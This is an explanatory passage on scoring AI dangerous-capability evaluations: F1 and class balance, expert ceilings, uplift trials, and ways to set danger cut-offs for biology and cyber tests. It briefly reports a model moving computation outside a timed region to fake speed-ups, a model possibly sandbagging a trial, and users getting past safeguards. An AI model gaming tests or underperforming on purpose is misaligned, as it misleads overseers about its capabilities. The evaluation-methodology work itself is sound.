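F1 fell by almost half from the balanced set to the imbalanced one, even though the model separated vulnerable from harmless code better on the imbalanced set, as measured by ROC area. (ROC area equals balanced accuracy here because the model gave only yes-or-no answers.) Recomputing the imbalanced result with 50.3% of cases positive gives an F1 of about 0.586, higher than the 0.546 on the balanced set, so the entire apparent decline comes from class balance.

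The improvement probably comes from a change in the harmless functions. In the balanced set, each harmless function was the repaired version of a vulnerable one and might differ from it by a single line. For the imbalanced set, Shu and colleagues added functions that had not changed in the project's history, which are presumably easier to tell apart from vulnerable ones. Designers who rebuild a test often change the balance and the difficulty together, so evaluators need to look at the two rates separately.

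The same test gave a more worrying result for a version of GPT-4o that Shu and colleagues had trained for the task. On the imbalanced set, it found only 8.3% of the vulnerable functions, but the published rates imply that it raised only 88 alarms and that 85 of them were right. An attacker who wants a short list of real vulnerabilities would much prefer this model to one that flags everything. Yet the model looks nearly useless on both metrics. Its F1 was 0.154, well below the 0.288 for always answering "vulnerable", and its rescaled F1 was −0.19. Its balanced accuracy was 0.54, barely above the floor.

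The model's precision might not hold in other code, since it may have learned quirks of this dataset, and an estimate from three false alarms is rough. If the rates did hold where 1% of functions were vulnerable, about 59% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 7.5% for the worked detector. An F1 below the floor is therefore not enough to clear a model in a risk decision, and the evaluator should also check its precision.

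Newer models show how much a balanced test can flatter a detector. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, whose company makes a rival model, tested six general-purpose models on 78 vulnerable and 72 harmless functions. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 correctly identified 64 of the vulnerable functions and raised 11 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.84. At PrimeVul's balance of 3%, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.24, and only one alarm in seven would be right. (A model also had to name the type of flaw to get credit, so always answering "vulnerable" would earn less than the usual formula gives.)

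This recalculation magnifies the uncertainty in a small test. With 11 false alarms among 72 harmless functions, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 9% to 25%. F1 at PrimeVul's balance could then be from 0.16 to 0.35, even if the true-positive rate is known exactly. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 600 harmless cases with no false alarms.

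### A biology test with a classifier as the judge

Class balance can also affect a test through the software that marks it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests whether language models generate toxic protein sequences, and uses a classifier to decide which ones are toxic. The paper compares four classifiers on 631 known toxins and 300 harmless proteins. It reports the share of toxins each one catches and the share of harmless proteins it correctly leaves alone. This is a sound choice because neither figure depends on the mix. With F1, a classifier that always answered "toxic" would have scored 0.81, because 68% of the proteins were toxic.

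The paper argues that missing a real toxin is far worse than flagging a harmless protein, and so favours classifiers that catch the most toxins. This is reasonable for screening proteins, but it can distort a measurement of what a model can do, because each false alarm makes the model look more dangerous. If the classifier flags a share a of the model's outputs, the estimated share that is really toxic is

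(a − f) / (t − f)

The most conservative of the four classifiers flagged 61.2% of the sequences. For illustration, if it caught 80% of toxins and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless proteins, the estimated share of toxins among the sequences would be 73%. If it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 50%, the estimate would be 25%. This correction assumes that the classifier is as reliable on AI-generated sequences as on natural proteins. Checking that would require making the proteins or finding another test of toxicity.

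### Human baselines and cut-offs

An expert baseline for a detection task usually has to come from a fairly balanced sample. If only 1% of the cases were positive, experts would have to examine 5,000 to see 50 positives. But an evaluator who compares the experts' F1 on a balanced sample with a model's F1 on a natural sample will get the wrong answer. Suppose experts catch 80% of positives with 10% false alarms on a balanced test, for an F1 of 0.84. A model that catches 90% with 5% false alarms is better in both respects, but on a sample with 1% positives its F1 is 0.26. If scores are rescaled so that 0 is the F1 from answering "yes" to every case (0.02) and 1 is the experts' F1 (0.84), the model gets 0.30 and seems to be less than a third of the way to expert level.

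The remedy is to publish the experts' two rates and calculate both F1 scores for the same mix of cases. This works only if experts behave the same way with either mix, but experts who know that vulnerabilities are rare may flag fewer of them. Where possible, the model and the experts should examine the same cases. Such comparisons are scarce in computer security. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies, found none with a controlled head-to-head comparison against human analysts' decisions.

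A fixed cut-off has the same weakness. If a company decides that an F1 of 0.6 is cause for concern, the detector in the worked example exceeds that cut-off only on tests with more than about 10.3% positives. A designer who added harmless functions to make the test more realistic could move the detector below the cut-off.

F1 alone does not contain enough information to convert the cut-off for the new test. These three detectors have the same F1 on a balanced test:

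| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 at 50% positive | F1 at 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 73% | 0.4% | 0.84 | 0.69 |

F1 on a balanced test doesn't distinguish them, but the last one would be far more useful to an attacker searching real code. An evaluator could instead state the cut-off as a true-positive rate at a maximum false-positive rate, as Ding and colleagues do, or as a calibrated F1 with the reference balance specified. Publishing the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN) lets anyone recalculate the result for a different balance.

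No formula can correct for every change in a rebuilt test. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), a detector with an F1 of 91% on a dataset called BigVul scored between 0% and 13% on three others, which differed in their code and labels as well as their class balance. Ding and colleagues report that a model called StarCoder2 fell similarly, from 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul. When they built PrimeVul, they also removed duplicates and corrected labels, having found that only about a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were right. When a test changes that much, the evaluator has to set a new cut-off and run the older models again.

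## Setting the ceiling: experts, full marks or no upper limit

The ceiling in the rescaling formula determines what a score of 1 means. On an ordinary test, an evaluator has four main choices.

| Ceiling | What a rescaled score of 1 means | What happens when models pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | The model does as well as an average qualified person | Every strong model is "above expert", so the label no longer separates them |
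| Best expert, or a group consensus | The model matches the strongest person tested, or a panel that pools its answers | No human result on this test is left to compare it with |
| Highest attainable score | The model gets everything right that the sound questions can test | The evaluator should suspect memorised answers or a bad estimate of the faulty questions |
| Full marks | The model agrees with the whole answer key | It can't happen |

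### After models pass the experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sets the cut-off on the Virology Capabilities Test at the virologists' average of 22.1%. Anthropic has kept this cut-off even though an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed it. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 58%. If guessing earns 6.25%, that score rescales to (58 − 6.25)/(22.1 − 6.25), or 3.3, where 0 is guessing and 1 is the virologists' average. In July, Anthropic had reported 45% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59% for Claude Opus 5. Both scores are above the cut-off, so it doesn't distinguish between the two models.

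The raw scores still separate these models, although small gaps mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic called the virology test saturated in 2025 because its models had passed the human average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and it was implausible that half the questions were unanswerable. They were right, as models have since gained about 15 points. The test could still separate models after it stopped being a useful comparison with experts. Other biology benchmarks had less room left. Ho and Berg found that models were mostly below the expert baselines in early 2023, but clearly above them and close to full marks on most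 of these tests by mid-2025.

A cut-off based on experts can also be much stricter than it sounds. Anthropic gave Opus 4 33 questions about biological weapons and set the cut-off at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them, which means at least 27. A model as good as the experts would beat them on about half. Opus 4 beat them on 17.

Some tests have a second, higher human ceiling. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has asked 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology to predict how well RNA sequences will work and to design better ones. Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the top performer's score. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's average score over eight attempts passed the first benchmark on both prediction and design, but did not pass the second on either.

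Using the average matters here because the best of several attempts has an advantage over a person's single attempt. By July, one of Opus 5's eight attempts had beaten the top person at predicting the properties of the best sequences. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised Opus 4's score from an average of 0.45 to 0.81. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right.

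A model sometimes cannot score above a group consensus. The virology test's answer key is itself a consensus among virologists, so a model that correctly disagreed with it would lose marks. Ho and Berg note that these problems are specialised enough to reach the limits of expert consensus.

### Faulty questions and the highest attainable score

Few large tests have a perfect answer key. Suppose a share e of the questions have wrong keys, and someone who knows the subject perfectly would still match the key on a share h of those, by luck or because the error is minor. The highest attainable score is then

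1 − e(1 − h)

If 8% of a test's answer keys are wrong and a perfect answerer matches none of them, the highest attainable score is 92%. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25% on average, a model that scores 88% would rescale to 63/67, or 0.94, with this ceiling and to 63/75, or 0.84, with full marks as the ceiling. An evaluator who used full marks would think the model had much more left to learn than it does.

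The difference matters most near the top of the scale. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated at 94%. On 198 questions, that leaves about 12 wrong. If all 12 have faulty answer keys, the test has nothing left to measure, but if they are just the hardest questions, they may be the most informative. The score alone doesn't show which is true, so specialists have to check the questions.

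An audit of the answer key should cover a random sample of questions as well as those that models miss. Correcting only the missed questions can only raise a model's score, because it leaves in place the marks the model gained by matching a wrong key. Even a random sample of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate of the share that are faulty. If specialists find 8 faulty questions, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so the highest attainable score could be anywhere from 85% to 96%.

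A score above the attainable maximum is suspect, because sound reasoning shouldn't reproduce the errors in a faulty answer key. The model may have seen the key in training, or the auditors may have wrongly rejected good questions. If neither is true, the attainable maximum must be at least about as high as any score a model has achieved, which puts it at about 59% or higher for the Virology Capabilities Test.

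### Full marks and the level that matters for harm

Full marks is the easiest ceiling to explain and needs no panel of experts. But it may be far above the score at which a model becomes dangerous. One of Anthropic's tests covers ten pathogens. For each, the model has to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. An attacker needs to succeed with only one pathogen, so a model could be dangerous at a tenth of full marks.

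Anthropic's cut-offs for this test have moved towards full marks. In July 2026, "high concern" meant evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, it means a perfect score, with all five grading criteria met for all ten pathogens on every method. A model could now succeed with nine of the ten pathogens and still fall short of "high concern". A perfect score would not prove much either, because Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to retire the test.

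On other tests, full marks may be too low a ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's system card describes a trial in which biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic emphasises that there would still be a significant gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts. So a rescaled score of 1 on that trial would not mean that the person could make the virus.

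### A fivefold threshold that needs 125%

The ceiling of a scale can make a threshold impossible to reach. In 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only the internet, which Anthropic chose as the most accessible alternative to a model. The other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards.

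Anthropic stated its threshold as a ratio of the assisted score to the control score. A ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The control group averaged 25%. As Ho and Berg pointed out in June 2025, five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. If full marks is 100%, the highest possible ratio with this control group is 4, and a ratio of 5 would require a control average of 20% or less.

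Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg guessed that this meant the difference between the two scores divided by the assisted score. Under that definition, 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5, so it also requires an assisted score of 125%. If raw uplift is the plain difference between the scores, the assisted group would need 105%. If it is the share of the gap between the control score and full marks that the model closes, the assisted group would need 85%, which is achievable. This last definition is the usual rescaling formula, with the control group's score as the floor.

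People with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control average. This ratio was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The ratio was also very uncertain, because the control average was 25% ± 13%. With a control average of 12%, the ratio would have been 5.3, and with 38% it would have been 1.7.

### Using odds instead

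One way to remove the upper limit is to compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 25% chance has odds of 1 to 3. Five times those odds is 5 to 3, or 62.5%. For a control score c and an odds ratio R (both as plain numbers), the assisted score is

Rc / (1 − c + Rc)

which is always below 1 if the control group sometimes fails.

| Control score | Five times the score | Five times the odds |
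|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20.8% |
| 25% | 125% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 250% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 400% | 95.2% |

Ratios of scores and ratios of odds nearly agree when success is rare, but differ greatly otherwise. Opus 4's 63% is 5.1 times the control group's 25% when both are converted to odds, so it would have just crossed a fivefold threshold. If "five times better" refers to scores, a model would need 125%, which is impossible. Anthropic can't have meant odds, because its published figure of 2.53 is a ratio of scores.

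Odds suit tasks with many steps. Raising the success rate on a single step from 90% to 98% adds only eight percentage points, but it raises the odds more than fivefold. If a procedure has 20 such steps and every one must work, the chance of completing it rises from 12% to 67%.

Odds are harder to interpret when the score is an average of marks, because a plan that earns 63% of the marks does not have a 63% chance of working. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical error, so if success had meant a plan without critical errors, the success rate would have been zero in both groups and the odds ratio undefined.

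Anthropic has replaced the fivefold threshold without explaining it. A revision of the system card in September 2025 still gave no range for the scores. That November, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 described a different trial, in which biologists wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The threshold was a score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18. The group using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's score, so the control group must have scored about 0.34. This threshold was reachable, at a score of about 0.68. But the control group in an earlier trial had less time and scored only about 0.27, so the same threshold would have required a score of just 0.55.

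By April 2026, Anthropic had dropped the ratio for the protocol trial and no longer listed the acquisition trial. The new benchmark for notable capability was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors. Claude Mythos Preview's group averaged 4.3, which would have met the November limit but missed the new one. One advantage of counting critical errors is that a better control group can't make the threshold harder to reach. It also puts the important end of the scale at zero errors, where a protocol might work.

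### Scales with no natural top

Some tests have no full marks, so the evaluator has to choose an anchor, a known result to compare scores against. Results on Atari games were an early warning about this choice. In 2015, DeepMind published results for DQN, one of the systems in the Video Pinball example. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, a professional games tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. With random play set to 0 and the tester's score as the ceiling, set to 1, DQN's rescaled score was 13.3, which looks vastly superhuman.

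Breakout does have a maximum, though, which is 864 points for clearing both walls of bricks, and the best human players have reached it. DQN's rescaled score is 0.46 with that maximum as the ceiling, compared with more than 13 when the ceiling is the score of a tester with a little practice. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* accordingly recommends human world records as a reference point. A drawback is that records may reflect years of practice at a single game.

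Speed-ups are a common modern example. Anthropic asks models to make code run faster and estimates how long an expert would need to match the gain. Its results for Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models also include an open-ended score for controlling a four-legged robot.

| Task | Expert effort | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours | 252× | 190× | 399× |
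| Speeding up language-model training | 4× in 4 to 8 hours | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Controlling a four-legged robot | 12 points in 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |

These anchors show that equal steps in speed-up take very different amounts of work. On the first task, an expert needs about 7 hours to go from 4× to 200×, and another 32 to reach 300×. This makes rescaling awkward. With no speed-up (1×) as the floor and 200× as the ceiling, Mythos Preview's 399× becomes a score of 2.0. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step, it becomes 1.13. Neither score shows how long an expert would take to reach 399×, because the anchors stop at 300×.

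Testing conditions can move a model past several anchors at once. An experimental scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools) raised Opus 4.6's score from 190× to 427×, from just below the 8-hour anchor to well above the 40-hour one. Open-ended scales also make cheating harder to spot, because no score is obviously impossible. Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation outside the part of the training code that the test timed, which made the code appear much faster. Anthropic checked the transcripts and excluded such attempts.

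RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, has anchors built into its scoring. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, but agents can score above 1. A score of 1 means only that the agent matched one expert's solution, and that expert might have done better with more time. In METR's original 2024 results, the best agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead when both had eight.

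Today's models can exceed a reference solution by so much that it is of little use as a ceiling. Anthropic's language-model training task has a similar design, with an expert solution that achieves a 4× speed-up. On a scale where no speed-up is 0 and the expert solution is 1, Mythos Preview scores 17.

Open-ended scores can still separate models after their cut-offs have stopped being useful for a safety decision. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting results on research tasks that had a maximum score because recent models did equally well on them. It kept the open-ended tasks for comparison but didn't use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached the company's threshold for automated research. Earlier models had already passed nearly all the cut-offs, so the tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on its own experience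 of whether the model could replace its researchers.

### Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon measures capability by the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. One way to write such a curve is

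odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project. METR expects people already familiar with the work to be faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in two hours. The agent's chance of success on individual two-hour tasks can also be far from 50%. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

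The formula sets no upper limit on the horizon, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A strong agent succeeds on most tasks, so estimating its horizon requires extending the curve to lengths where there is little data. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. Its estimated 50% horizon is 16 hours if the curve's slope, b, is 1, but only about 10 hours if b is 1.5. A few results on the longest tasks could determine which estimate is reported.

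Errors in the human times have a similar effect, because they flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an estimate that correcting these errors would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR expects the same correction to raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%. Fixing a separate mistake in the curve-fitting had already lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

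A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from the old and new task sets. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer and Opus 4.5's was 11% longer, while those of two older versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter. The long-term trend hardly changed, with horizons still doubling about every 196 days. The rate of growth therefore seems more reliable than any one model's horizon. But a cut-off in hours, such as Anthropic's former checkpoint of completing a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, depends on the individual model's horizon.

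## Deciding where on the scale the danger line goes

An evaluator has to base the cut-off on the wording of the capability threshold, because neither end of a rescaled scale marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. On a scale where 1 is expert level, a model could be a serious risk at 0.3 or no risk at 1.5. Most capability thresholds compare the model with something other than an expert's score.

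### What the frameworks compare a model with

OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which it defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. The threshold depends on how much further these people would get with the model than with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", such as that year's search engines and textbooks. OpenAI was still applying this version of the threshold when it designated Astra in September 2026, although it had promised a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

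*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main companies' wording. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set the cyber threshold at uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 replaced that version in April 2026. In a note added to its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

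Anthropic's April 2026 policy sets its lower biological threshold at a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The wording gives no baseline for "significantly". Anthropic wrote that month that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold. It also conceded that many existing models already give "significant help" towards the novel weapons in its upper threshold if the phrase is taken at face value, but it considered that reading too literal to match the risk it had in mind.

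| Threshold | What the framework compares the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, "High" | What novices could do with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Expected harm without generative AI |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, "High" | What its own researchers could do in 2024 |
| Anthropic, AI research | The rate of progress without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, loss of control | Expert humans |

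The last row comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. At the middle tier for loss of control, the model's impact is broadly equivalent to that of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and at the top tier it is "superior to the most expert humans". This is the only row in which an expert baseline measures what the threshold describes, rather than serving as a substitute for it.

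The amount of harm that counts also varies, even within one company. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the governance framework, a single incident counts if it causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. An evaluator who derives a cut-off from a level of harm has to say which level they used.

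### From expert scores to novice uplift

Uplift is the difference between what novices achieve with the model and what they achieve without it, so calculating it doesn't require an expert's score. In the opening example, the model scored 45% on laboratory troubleshooting and biologists averaged 38%. If novices with a search engine score 10% on the same questions, the model could help them a great deal. If they already score 40%, the model can help them only a little, although it still outscores the biologists.

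Novices may also get less help from a model than it could give, because they ask the wrong questions or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. But a model that performs worse than experts may still be the best help a novice can get.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026 by the data company Scale AI with SecureBio and others, measured uplift directly. Novices worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, one group with access to language models and the other with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

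The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. An evaluator who tested only the models would have overestimated what these novices achieved, though perhaps not what they could learn to achieve with practice. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The large ratio is good evidence that models help novices answer difficult biological questions, but all the tasks took place on a computer, so it is much weaker evidence that models would help novices grow a virus.

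Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study that compared attack plans made with and without language models and found no significant difference in viability. They also compare Anthropic's protocol-writing trials with scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which virologists averaged about 22%.

| Model | Virology score | Protocol score compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | About 35% | 1.82 times |
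| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |

All three models scored far above the virologists, and each scored higher than the last, but the help people got from them did not rise each time. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for these ratios, so the reversal may be noise. Anterola and colleagues also suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed.

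Even a good uplift trial may not match the wording of a threshold. A control group that uses today's internet will see AI-written answers in ordinary searches, so it has better tools than anyone had in 2021. The measured uplift will then be smaller than what OpenAI's threshold describes. Trials are also slow and expensive, while companies release models every few weeks. Most decisions therefore begin with a score on an automated test, and someone has to choose the cut-off.

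### A cut-off at expert level

When the scale ends at the expert baseline, the simplest choice is to put the cut-off there, at 1. This requires a sound baseline and a reason to think that lack of access to an expert is what holds novices back. OpenAI's governance framework comes close to giving that reason. Its examples for the middle biological tier include information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet.

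A threshold set at parity with experts is crossed too early if a novice with an expert on the telephone would still fail at the bench. It is crossed too late if mediocre advice is enough, which is plausible for an attacker who can ask a thousand questions and has no other adviser. The expert's score doesn't show which is the case. Parity works best as a signal to start an uplift trial, and only while new models might still score below it.

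### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A single cut-off has to serve two conflicting purposes. It should be low enough to rule danger out, meaning that almost every dangerous model would score above it, but also high enough to rule danger in, meaning that almost no harmless model would. Shanghai AI Lab makes a similar distinction with its yellow line for early warning and its red line for intolerable risk.

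Suppose that before a test, evaluators think there is a 30% chance a model has reached the capability threshold. They expect dangerous and harmless models to score as follows.

| Score | Share of dangerous models | Share of harmless models | Chance of danger after this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| 40% to 80% | 55% | 48% | 33% |
| Above 80% | 40% | 2% | 90% |

A score below 40% is reassuring, a score above 80% is alarming, and a score in between barely changes the evaluators' estimate of the risk. If they had used 40% as their only cut-off and treated every higher score as proof of danger, they would have been wrong about most of those scores, because the chance of danger after a score above 40% is about 45%.

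OpenAI's procedure uses the lower kind of cut-off. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may conclude that the model lacks the capability. Otherwise, the group can declare that the model has crossed the risk threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI also acknowledges that passing some tests doesn't establish that a model has reached the risk threshold, though failing them can help rule it out.

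The main difficulty is that the shares in the table are judgments, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure them. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to be optimistic about them. A low score may also come from weak testing. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what attackers might eventually get out of a model, so a rule-out cut-off needs a margin for better tools and prompts. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework suggests either a testing method that overcomes this or a conservative upper bound on the score.

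Rule-out cut-offs also stop being useful once every new model exceeds them, as happened with nearly all of Anthropic's tests of automated research. The company then needs a harder test or other evidence.

### Asking a panel of experts

Placing the danger line takes judgment, and a structured panel at least makes that judgment visible. In a Delphi study, specialists give estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In their STREAM reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a Delphi panel divides a test's scale into bands at 45% and 65%. An evaluator could use the lower boundary to rule danger out and the upper one to rule it in.

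Even with two boundaries, evaluators need a rule for uncertain scores. The model from the opening example scores exactly 45%. On 100 questions, its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so it could belong in the lowest or middle band. If the lower boundary is meant to rule out danger, the evaluator should place the model in the middle band.

The Angoff method, a common way of setting pass marks for professional examinations, breaks the judgment down by question. Each panel member imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass, then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The cut-off is the average of all the estimates. For a safety test, the borderline candidate would be a model only just able to give a novice dangerous help.

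Suppose the panel expects that model to get 90% of 40 basic questions right, 60% of 40 harder ones and 30% of the 20 hardest. The cut-off is 36 + 24 + 6 correct answers out of 100, or 66%. If the questions have four options, no estimate should normally be below the chance level of 25%. If the individual cut-offs of ten panel members have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is about 3 points, so a different panel could easily have chosen 62% or 70%.

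The weak point is that the panel has to imagine the borderline candidate. Examiners have met many newly qualified nurses or pilots, but nobody on the panel has seen a model known to be at the borderline of danger. AI models also fail in unfamiliar ways and may get a very hard question right after missing an easy one. Before the final round of judgments, examiners often show panels how real candidates performed. An AI panel could likewise be shown question-by-question results from older models that have been through uplift trials. It should fix its cut-off before seeing how the new model did.

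Who sits on the panel also matters, because a panel drawn only from the people who wrote the questions would know the test well but might know much less about what stops an attacker. Anterola and colleagues want panels on biological risk to include people who know biological weapons, people who work in biodefence, and biosecurity specialists who can interpret the tests. Angoff leaves a better record than Delphi, since a critic can dispute the estimate for a particular question. Delphi works better when the test has long tasks with partial credit, or when the panel has to weigh several tests together.

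### Modelling expected harm

The most ambitious approach starts from the damage itself. For each way of attacking, expected harm in a year is

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average damage from a success. The harm due to AI is the value of E with the model minus its value without it, added up over all the ways of attacking. If someone decides how much additional harm is tolerable, and knows how test scores affect N, P and h, the cut-off follows by calculation.

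One of Anterola and colleagues' illustrative entries is the theft of passwords through fraudulent messages. They assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per successful attempt, for a total of $80 billion a year. If a model increased attempts by only 10% and raised the success rate only from 10% to 11%, the total would rise by $16.8 billion to $96.8 billion.

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for downloadable weights because users can remove the safeguards. A cut-off based on capability alone leaves out this factor, even though the same test score could be acceptable for a model that only staff can use and unacceptable for one that anybody can download.

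With illustrative values, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, the company's safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Both figures are much less certain than they look, because they depend on an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end of that interval, the additional harm would be $13.6 billion and the exposure target 7.4%. At the high end, they would be $136 billion and 0.74%. The factors for different kinds of release are the paper's own assumptions.

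About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from the least skilled kinds of attack, such as mass fraud. Defenders also use AI against these attacks, which the model doesn't account for, but removing that part would still leave $18.25 billion. A deeper problem is that the $1 billion comparison comes from California law, which concerns a single incident, while the estimate is a year's total of mostly small crimes. Many thefts could add up to more than $1 billion without any event that resembled a catastrophe, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

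### An illustrative cyber floor

These sums don't affect the "floor" that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber, meaning a minimum threshold that every company would accept. The floor uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, known as TLO, on which the UK AI Security Institute has tested successive models. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

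| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first successes mark a visible change. A threshold of "more than zero" is also harder to dispute than one of 5% or 10%. The choice of metric matters too, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the table completed the same average number of steps but different numbers of full attacks, although with ten attempts each that difference could be luck.

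The rule requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the matter, but a single success is always enough to put it above zero. The rule's strictness therefore depends on how many times the evaluator tries. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger it 40% of the time in ten attempts and 92% of the time in fifty.

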